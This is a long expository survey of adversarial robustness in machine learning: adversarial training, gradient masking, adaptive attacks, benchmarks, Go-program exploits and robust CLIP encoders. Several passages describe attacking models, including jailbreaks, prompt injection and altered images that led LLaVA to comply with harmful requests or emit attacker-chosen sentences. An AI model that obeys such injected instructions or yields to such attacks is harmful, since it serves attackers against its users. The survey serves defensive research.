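# Making trained models resist adversarial inputs, and detecting attacks from patterns of queries

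## Adversarial inputs and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known cases come from image classification, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model confidently mislabel an image it would otherwise get right. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example of a panda picture that a classifier labels a gibbon after a slight change to its pixels. The weakness matters wherever someone gains from a model's mistakes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention malicious software that a detector passes as harmless, spam that gets through a filter and advertisements that get past a blocker. They also mention self-driving cars that misread road signs, though they doubt that many real attackers would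 have a financial reason to cause this.

### The definition

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a label. Write $y$ for the true label. Then $x'$ is an adversarial input if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. That is roughly the definition of Carlini and colleagues. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ask instead that $f(x') \ne f(x)$, which makes a difference only for images that the model had wrong to begin with. Some attackers want any error at all, and others want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

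Researchers usually measure the distance with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values in all. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

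All this assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter the true label, which is mostly correct. But a norm limits what the attacker may do and doesn't fully describe what looks similar to a person, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which an attack had fooled their best model. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered images, and from those answers the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. They estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90 percent, assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right. The human labellers were few and not independent,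 but 100 percent is still probably the wrong target for this test.

### Why small changes can be enough

Take the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds only 0.0003 to the score. All the contributions point the same way, however, and the total moves by

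$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

An image that scored −0.5, well on the "not cat" side, can now score about 0.46 and be classified as a cat, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less.

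Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker can change each of $n$ inputs by up to $\varepsilon$, and the weights have average size $m$, a linear model's score can move by $\varepsilon m n$. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each one is tiny. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly, and used that idea to develop a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient (how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel) and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images.

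The arithmetic is exact for a linear model. The attack also works on deep networks, but perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. Many deep networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the path between them than along a path in a random direction.

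### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as a customer of an online image-labelling service does. Some services return a confidence score for each label, while others return only the label. Scores help the attacker because a small drop in confidence shows that a change to the input helped, even before the label changes. Chen and colleagues consider label-only access more realistic.

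Query-based attacks, one of the two main types of black-box attack, search by trial and error. In one version, used when the model returns only labels, the attacker starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it in small steps towards the picture he wants the model to get wrong, keeping the wrong label throughout. To choose each step, he queries many random points nearby and uses the answers to estimate the gradient. This takes a long series of queries, most of them nearly identical.

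In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains another model for the same task, uses full white-box access to make adversarial inputs for it, and sends the finished inputs to the target. This requires no search on the target, and Chen and colleagues call it a zero-query attack. The attack sometimes fails, but two models often make the same errors even when their architectures or training data differ.

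### Language models

The definition of an adversarial input changes little for models that answer questions about pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) defines one as an image with a small, bounded change that causes the model to give a text answer significantly different from the expected one, rather than a wrong label.

Resistance is harder to measure for text. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in data it reads, such as a web page or an email, against its user's wishes. The attacker is then a third party and the user is the victim. Neither attack is limited to small changes to an existing input. The writer of a jailbreak need not start from any particular harmless text and may fill several pages. Malware detection had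 the same problem earlier. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker there must preserve the program's harmful behaviour but can change any amount of the file.

It is hard to say what a defence should cover without a budget, and training against one sort of change may do nothing for another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that stronger training against word swaps made models that score text, including those that rank search results, steadily more resistant to such swaps. The training did not reliably help against passages inserted into the text.

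### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Researchers have to name the attack because they usually cannot compute a deep network's accuracy in the true worst case. The measured figure is only an upper limit on that worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. The figure can also be misleadingly high if a defence hides useful gradients from the attack without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. For images, most researchers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

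Measured robustness depends just as much on the attacker's access to the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) hardened a CIFAR-10 network, which then had 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images. The same network's accuracy was 45.8 percent under their strongest white-box attack at 8/255, 64.2 percent under attacks transferred from a second network trained separately in the same way, and about 86 percent under attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained copy.

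The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they wanted. It is the usual measure for language models, where there is no budget to state. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt, so the rate is not always 100 percent minus robust accuracy. For example, the white-box attacker succeeded on about 48 percent of the images that Mądry's network had classified correctly before the attack.

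A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless queries, or of harmless users, that it flags. The rate per query can differ greatly from the rate per user. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary training images sent in random order. At that rate, a harmless customer who sends a thousand images should expect about one flag, and in their scheme a customer can lose their account because of a flag. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

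### Adversarial training

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training: training on worst-case inputs that an attack searches for anew as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues put it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximization is an attack: with the weights fixed, it finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss on one image the most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the training data, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

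For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. They repeated these moves seven times in their CIFAR-10 runs. The repetition matters because networks they trained at this budget against the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues could handle the narrow set of inputs which that method produces but had no resistance to the repeated search. Network size matters too, since small networks trained against strong attacks assigned every image to the same class.

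If the highest loss that any permitted change could cause (the inner maximum) were small, no permitted change could fool the model. In practice, the search for this maximum finds only a good candidate. To test how good, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This makes it less likely that some permitted change would cause a much higher loss, but doesn't rule it out.

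Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, which are single runs of the model on the data. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. With ten search steps, finding the altered image takes about 21, and updating the weights on the clean and altered images together takes another six. The total of 27 is nine times that of an ordinary step. Their best model trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71 percent robust accuracy and 93.68 percent clean accuracy. They extrapolate that matching people on this test of thumbnail pictures would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

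Clean accuracy usually falls as well. The network of Mądry and colleagues could reach 95.2 percent with ordinary training, about eight points more than after hardening. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made the same comparison for 186 hardened models from a public leaderboard:

| Test set and budget | Models | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
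| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and ImageNet has larger photographs. The loss of accuracy is measured against an ordinary model of the same architecture, but for about half of the hardened models Bunzel found no published figure for such a model and used a related architecture, so the averages are rough. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Whether the loss is unavoidable is an open question. On the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error rate on ordinary inputs fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent after adversarial training.

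### Natural corruption is a different problem

Blur, sensor noise and bad weather also cause errors, but nobody chooses them to fool the model. Robustness to them is an average over conditions that happen to occur, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case an attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of showing a failure. Random testing is therefore likely to miss rare failures that an attacker could find by choosing inputs deliberately.

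Training on random noise also does not prepare a model for adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on images with random noise of the same size as the changes allowed to the attacker, and it still misclassified 86.2 percent of adversarial inputs with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with another. Adversarial training reduced the error rate from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. As in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce difficult inputs for the model to learn from. A model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel also withstands any noise that small, but it may still fail on a heavy blur, which can change a pixel by much more.

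### Changing the model, or watching its use

The first of two families of defence changes the model's weights or architecture. Adversarial training belongs to this family. These changes are present in every copy of the model, so they can help even against an attacker who has one. However, they require extra training and reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which affects every harmless user.

In the second family of defenses, the operator leaves the model unchanged and monitors how people use it. One form is stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. This does not reduce clean accuracy, but the detector flags some harmless users by mistake. It also works only if the operator controls access to the model, because someone with the weights can search for adversarial inputs in private. Even with controlled access, the detector may miss a transfer attack, which can arrive as a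 single ordinary-looking query. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining the two families, monitoring for query-based attacks and training the model to resist transferred ones.

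## What an adaptive attack is and what surviving one shows

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The attacker studies the defence, looks for the part it depends on and builds the search for adversarial inputs around that part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences.

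The standard follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and an operator can't easily replace a deployed defence each time someone works it out. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture, its weights and the whole defence. If the defence makes random choices as it runs, the attacker knows how it makes them but not their outcomes, which are the closest equivalent to a key.

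### What failed attacks prove

Suppose a team attacks its own hardened classifier, most of the attacks fail, and the team concludes that the model is robust. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. On most test images, the attacks found no permitted change that made the model answer wrongly.
2. If there had been such a change, these attacks would have found it.
3. Real attackers will keep to the same budget and have no more access than the team had.
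4. The test images resemble the inputs that the model will receive in use.

The team has observed only premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 concern conditions outside the test, so they can be false even if the test was perfect. Athalye and colleagues note, for example, that training only against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. But most published defences that were later broken failed within the budget their inventors had chosen, because premise 2 was false.

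Some notation shows how much is left without premise 2. Let $\Delta$ be the set of permitted changes and $\delta_A(x)$ the change that attack $A$ picks for image $x$. Over $n$ test images, the true robust accuracy $R^*$ and the measured one $R_A$ are

$$R^* = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\}, \qquad R_A = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i+\delta_A(x_i))=y_i\}.$$

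An attack chooses one of the permitted changes to each image, so any image that withstands all of them also withstands the attack. The accuracy measured under the attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, $R^* \le R_A$. Failed attacks establish only this upper bound, which can be very loose. For example, an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged gives a measured robust accuracy equal to the model's clean accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing $R^*$ is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even with a single layer. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and the provable figure is often far below the true value.

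### Gradient masking

Premise 2 most often fails because of gradient masking, the hiding of useful gradients. A model with one input, a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, shows how this works. The model computes the score $s(x) = x - 0.5$ and answers "bright" if the score is zero or more, and "dark" otherwise. Suppose an input of 0.45 has the true label "dark", and changes of up to 0.1 don't alter that label. The slope of $s$ is 1 everywhere, so the attacker can see that raising $x$ raises the score. They raise $x$ to 0.55, and the model answers "bright".

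Now the defender replaces the score with a step function:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x < 0.5,\\ +1 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The new model gives the same answer as the old one for every input. Its decision boundary is still at 0.5, and it still gets 0.55 wrong. But $h$ is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A gradient search that starts at 0.45 therefore stays there. Measured robust accuracy on this one input rises from 0 to 100 percent, while true robust accuracy is still 0.

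An attacker who knows about the step can get round it easily. A quarter of the permitted range, 0.35 to 0.55, lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so at least one of ten random guesses will succeed about 94 percent of the time. Guessing works badly with thousands of pixels, but the attacker can also take the gradient of the smooth function $s$ and use it against $h$. Athalye and colleagues generalized this idea. They ran the defended model unchanged to get its answers, and replaced the layer without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation only when computing gradients.

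Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the usual training loss has almost no gradient once the right label's probability is close to 1. If the right label scores 5 and its only rival scores 2, the rival's probability is about 4.7 percent. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision the same but lowers the rival's probability to about $e^{-300}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient vanishes too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this fault. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent failed until they divided the scores by a constant.

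Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. Some of these defences use operations without a usable derivative, like the step above. Others make random choices, so any single gradient is a noisy sample. Still others feed the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large.

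Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking, all cases where an attack does worse than it should: a one-step search beats a repeated one, an attacker who can only send queries beats one who has the weights, random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed, a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case of masking, a limitation Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged.

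### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences against white-box attack that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018, excluding those that came with proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0 percent for four of the seven and to 5, 9 and 55 percent for the rest. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy, about what they had claimed, and the other defence kept 15 percent against perturbations half as large.

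According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, and about a third had in 2018. By 2020 nearly all had faced one, usually run by their own inventors. The same researchers then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. They chose the thirteen for variety, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they selected, and all but one of the teams behind the defences replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

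Adaptive evaluations had missed this partly because many teams reused an attack that had beaten another defence, without adapting it to their own. Some teams had set the attack to maximize the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might have ended on an input the model classified correctly. The attacks that succeeded used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that combined adversarial training with a new idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

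The claim that a defence "survived an adaptive attack" means little until one knows who attacked it and how hard they tried. People testing their own defence have an obvious reason to stop early. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while the defender has to show that there is none. The best evidence short of a proof is an accuracy under attack that hardly falls while many outsiders try to lower it. The network of Mądry and colleagues is an example. When Croce and colleagues compared the attacks that researchers had tried on it, the best lowered its accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points more than the second best.

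### A fixed set of attacks

Few teams can count on that much outside attention. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that anyone could run a decent test without choosing any settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

Two of them are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand the scaling problem described above:

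$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{r - t}{m_1 - m_3}.$$

Here $t$ is the true label's score, $r$ is the highest score among the other labels, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. The FAB attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than increasing a loss within a fixed limit on the change. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients, so it can find errors that gradient masking hides from the other attacks.

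Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, fixes the test images and the budgets. Its maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of accepting submitters' figures. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features mostly hinder standard attacks without removing errors, but they accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking.

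In early 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56 percent at 8/255. In Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which took its models from this leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 leader reached 75.28 percent, and the leaders on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet scored lower. No entry is newer than 2024, so these standings are about two years old. CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 average only 53.4 percent.

A high place on this leaderboard does not mean that a model has survived an adaptive attack. AutoAttack adjusts its step size to each model, but its method was otherwise fixed before the defence existed. A developer can also run it repeatedly and keep whichever version scores best, so even an honest team may end up with a model selected for its resistance to these four attacks in particular. One defence on the leaderboard had a published robust accuracy of 52.4 percent, but AutoAttack measured 18.5 percent.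 Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better on it than the attacks that use gradients, which is one of the signs of masking. They ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects this pattern, and the leaderboard lists lower results from outside attackers next to its own. Croce and Hein call their set of attacks a minimal test for a new defence and don't claim that it is definitive.

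### Can AI systems do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Language models that read papers and write code might change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, given the description and code of a published image defence, can produce adversarial images that beat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations by researchers, from 46 papers, and 24 tidy versions written for a course on the subject.

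The agent that did best on the researchers' code succeeded against 21 percent of those defences and 54 percent of the course versions. Another agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat 75 percent of the course versions but only 13 percent of the real ones. Untidy research code seems to have caused much of the difficulty. It hinders people too, since the team tried to run 211 defences and could not get most of them working after a few hours' effort. The team also warns against treating any one success as a definitive break, because they may have set up some defences badly. These results date from March 2025 and come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026.

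### The Go programs

In the board game Go, an attacker can adapt by training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences this way in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Two of the defences change a program's weights, and the third changes its architecture. They mainly studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by playing against itself and chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits", and more visits per move mean stronger play. One of the defended versions they tested was already superhuman at 64 visits.

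Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program won 97 percent of games against the 2022 version at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent even at ten million, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, and KataGo misjudges the ring as safe until the attacker captures it. Amateurs easily defend by capturing the small group first.

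Go looks like a promising place to fix such a flaw because the attacker can make only legal moves and the program plays far better than people in ordinary games. The attacker in the study could query the program's network but could not see its weights or gradients. The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers that predated the defence and against new ones that Tseng and colleagues trained to beat them.

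| Defence | Earlier attackers' win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Added training positions, May 2024 version | – | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | low single digits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
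| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

**Added positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from handmade positions containing the ring. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but the new attackers in the table beat it with rings of a different shape. Another attacker exploited an unrelated situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from taking one back. That attacker, trained with 6 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it did worse when KataGo searched more. The developer then added positions from these attacks to the training, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to another ring.

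Tseng and colleagues next tried repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved program. Given at least 16 visits, the program usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The last attacker, which was trained for longer than the others, still won the 59 and 42 percent of games shown in the table. The researchers also trained a new attacker without access to the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to. Using about 5 percent of the program's compute, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defensive training also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original undefended KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the hardened version.

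KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of that type from scratch. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Training the attacker took more than four times as much computing in total as training the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. The further training took about 409 days of computing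 on one graphics chip, compared with 563 for the transformer.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would escape it, but they now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about rings. The two changes to the weights did stop the attacks used in training, and the newer attackers generally won less often as the program searched more. But the protection didn't extend to variants that a person would handle just as easily, and finding a new variant usually took a fraction of the compute used to train the program.

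Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in tasks more open-ended than Go. They may be right, but their study can't establish it. If the weakness comes from self-play, models that learn from photographs or human writing may not share it. The amount of computing needed to generate attacks also differs. Mądry and colleagues could search for a new adversarial version of an image in seven steps, so they trained their network on new attacks throughout. In the Go arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, and the program faced only a handful of opponents. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might produce a robust Go program.

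## Replacing the weights of a trained image model

Few owners of a large image model would retrain it from scratch just to make it harder to fool. Changing the existing weights takes less compute. There are four ways to do this, which differ in what they require and how much of the model they leave unchanged.

| Operation | What it requires | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights on adversarial inputs | Training images, and a new search for an altered version of each one as the weights change | The architecture |
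| Exchanging one component | A robust replacement whose outputs closely match those of the old component | The rest of the system |
| Averaging or adding weights | Donor models with the same architecture and usually the same starting weights, at least one of them robust; no further training | The architecture |
| Editing a few layers | A small set of examples of the behaviour to change, and little computation | All other layers |

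Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually for a short time. Fine-tuning on adversarial inputs is a form of adversarial training. FARE, the best-studied method for large image models, fine-tunes one component this way, and anyone can now put that component into a larger system.

### A robust encoder for CLIP

The component belongs to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of an image close to that of its caption. This lets CLIP sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on (zero-shot classification). It compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase whose embedding is at the smallest angle to the picture's (the highest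 cosine similarity). Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same image encoder and pass its output to a language model.

Systems that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, altered images by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions and then gave them to LLaVA, which has a different language model. LLaVA's score fell to 25.5, compared with 115.5 on ordinary images. (The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.)

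FARE fine-tunes the image encoder $\phi$ to minimize this loss, summed over the training images:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original encoder, whose weights stay fixed, $x$ is a clean image and $z$ is an altered version of it. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of $z$ and the original encoder's embedding of $x$, using the $z$ within the budget that makes this distance largest. The images need no labels because the original encoder's embeddings are the targets.

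If this loss is close to zero for an image, the new encoder gives the clean image almost the same embedding as the old encoder did, because the clean image is itself one of the permitted choices of $z$. The language model then receives nearly the same input it was trained to use, so it does not need retraining. Every altered version within the budget also gets an embedding close to the old encoder's embedding of the clean image, so an attacker can change the language model's input only slightly.

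Mao and colleagues' earlier method, TeCoA, doesn't have this property. It fine-tunes the encoder to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly, using only the names of ImageNet's classes, so the embeddings of other things can drift. Its loss also depends only on the angles between embeddings. If the new encoder doubled the length of every embedding, the loss would stay the same, but a language model that takes the raw embeddings as input would receive unfamiliar values.

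Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small shift in an embedding also has only a limited effect on zero-shot classification. If an embedding of length $\ell$ moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most $2d/\ell$. For example, with a length of 20 and a shift of 1, the limit is 0.1. This bound doesn't certify robustness, because $d$ isn't guaranteed to be small for every permitted change to the image.

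In practice the loss is well above zero. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by a mean squared distance of 904. For an encoder trained with FARE at 4/255, the distance from the original clean embeddings was 82 for attacked images and 48 for clean ones. For TeCoA, the distance for clean images was 293.

The argument for replacing the encoder also doesn't fully apply to LLaVA, because FARE's training compares a single summary vector per image, while LLaVA uses a separate vector for each part of the image, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried training on all the vectors and found no improvement, so training on the summary vector alone seems to work, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

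The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with ten search steps per image. This required about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

### Results with the new encoder in place

The table shows how LLaVA performed with each encoder, with the rest of the system unchanged. "Captions" gives CIDEr scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. "Questions" gives the percentage of questions about pictures that LLaVA answered correctly. The attacker had white-box access to the whole system, including the new encoder.

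| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |

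FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack the two are close, and TeCoA is slightly ahead on questions. Both do much better under attack than the original encoder, but at 4/255, an attacker who only wants to make LLaVA's answers worse can still reduce the more robust FARE encoder to less than half its clean score on both tasks.

Making LLaVA produce one particular sentence is much harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried this with six target sentences, including a false warning of a stock-market crash and a link to a website, on 25 images each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 images at budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. It never succeeded against FARE trained at 4/255. Against FARE trained at 2/255, it succeeded on no images at a budget of 2/255 and on three at 4/255.

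The tests do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" after the exchange. An attack that worked on 2 percent of images would still fail on all 150 about one time in twenty, and a better search might work more often. Cutting the search from 10,000 steps to 500 lowered the attack's success rate on the undefended model at 2/255 to 59 percent.

The other figures should be read with some caution because FARE's inventors ran the attacks themselves. They had the right access for an adaptive attack, and FARE has no random or non-differentiable steps that an attack would need to work around. But their own comparison shows that the measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. With FARE trained at 4/255, OpenFlamingo kept a caption score of 55.6 under an attack that two of the team had published a year earlier. Their new series of attacks lowered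 the score to 21.7 on the same images, and took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

A preliminary test of jailbreaks paired 40 harmful requests with images altered by an existing attack, which could change pixels by far more than the attacks used in training. When the limit on changes was 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23. But it also complied with 12 or 13 requests when the images had not been altered. A robust image encoder can remove the extra help an altered image gives, but it doesn't make the language model more likely to refuse a harmful request when the image is unaltered.

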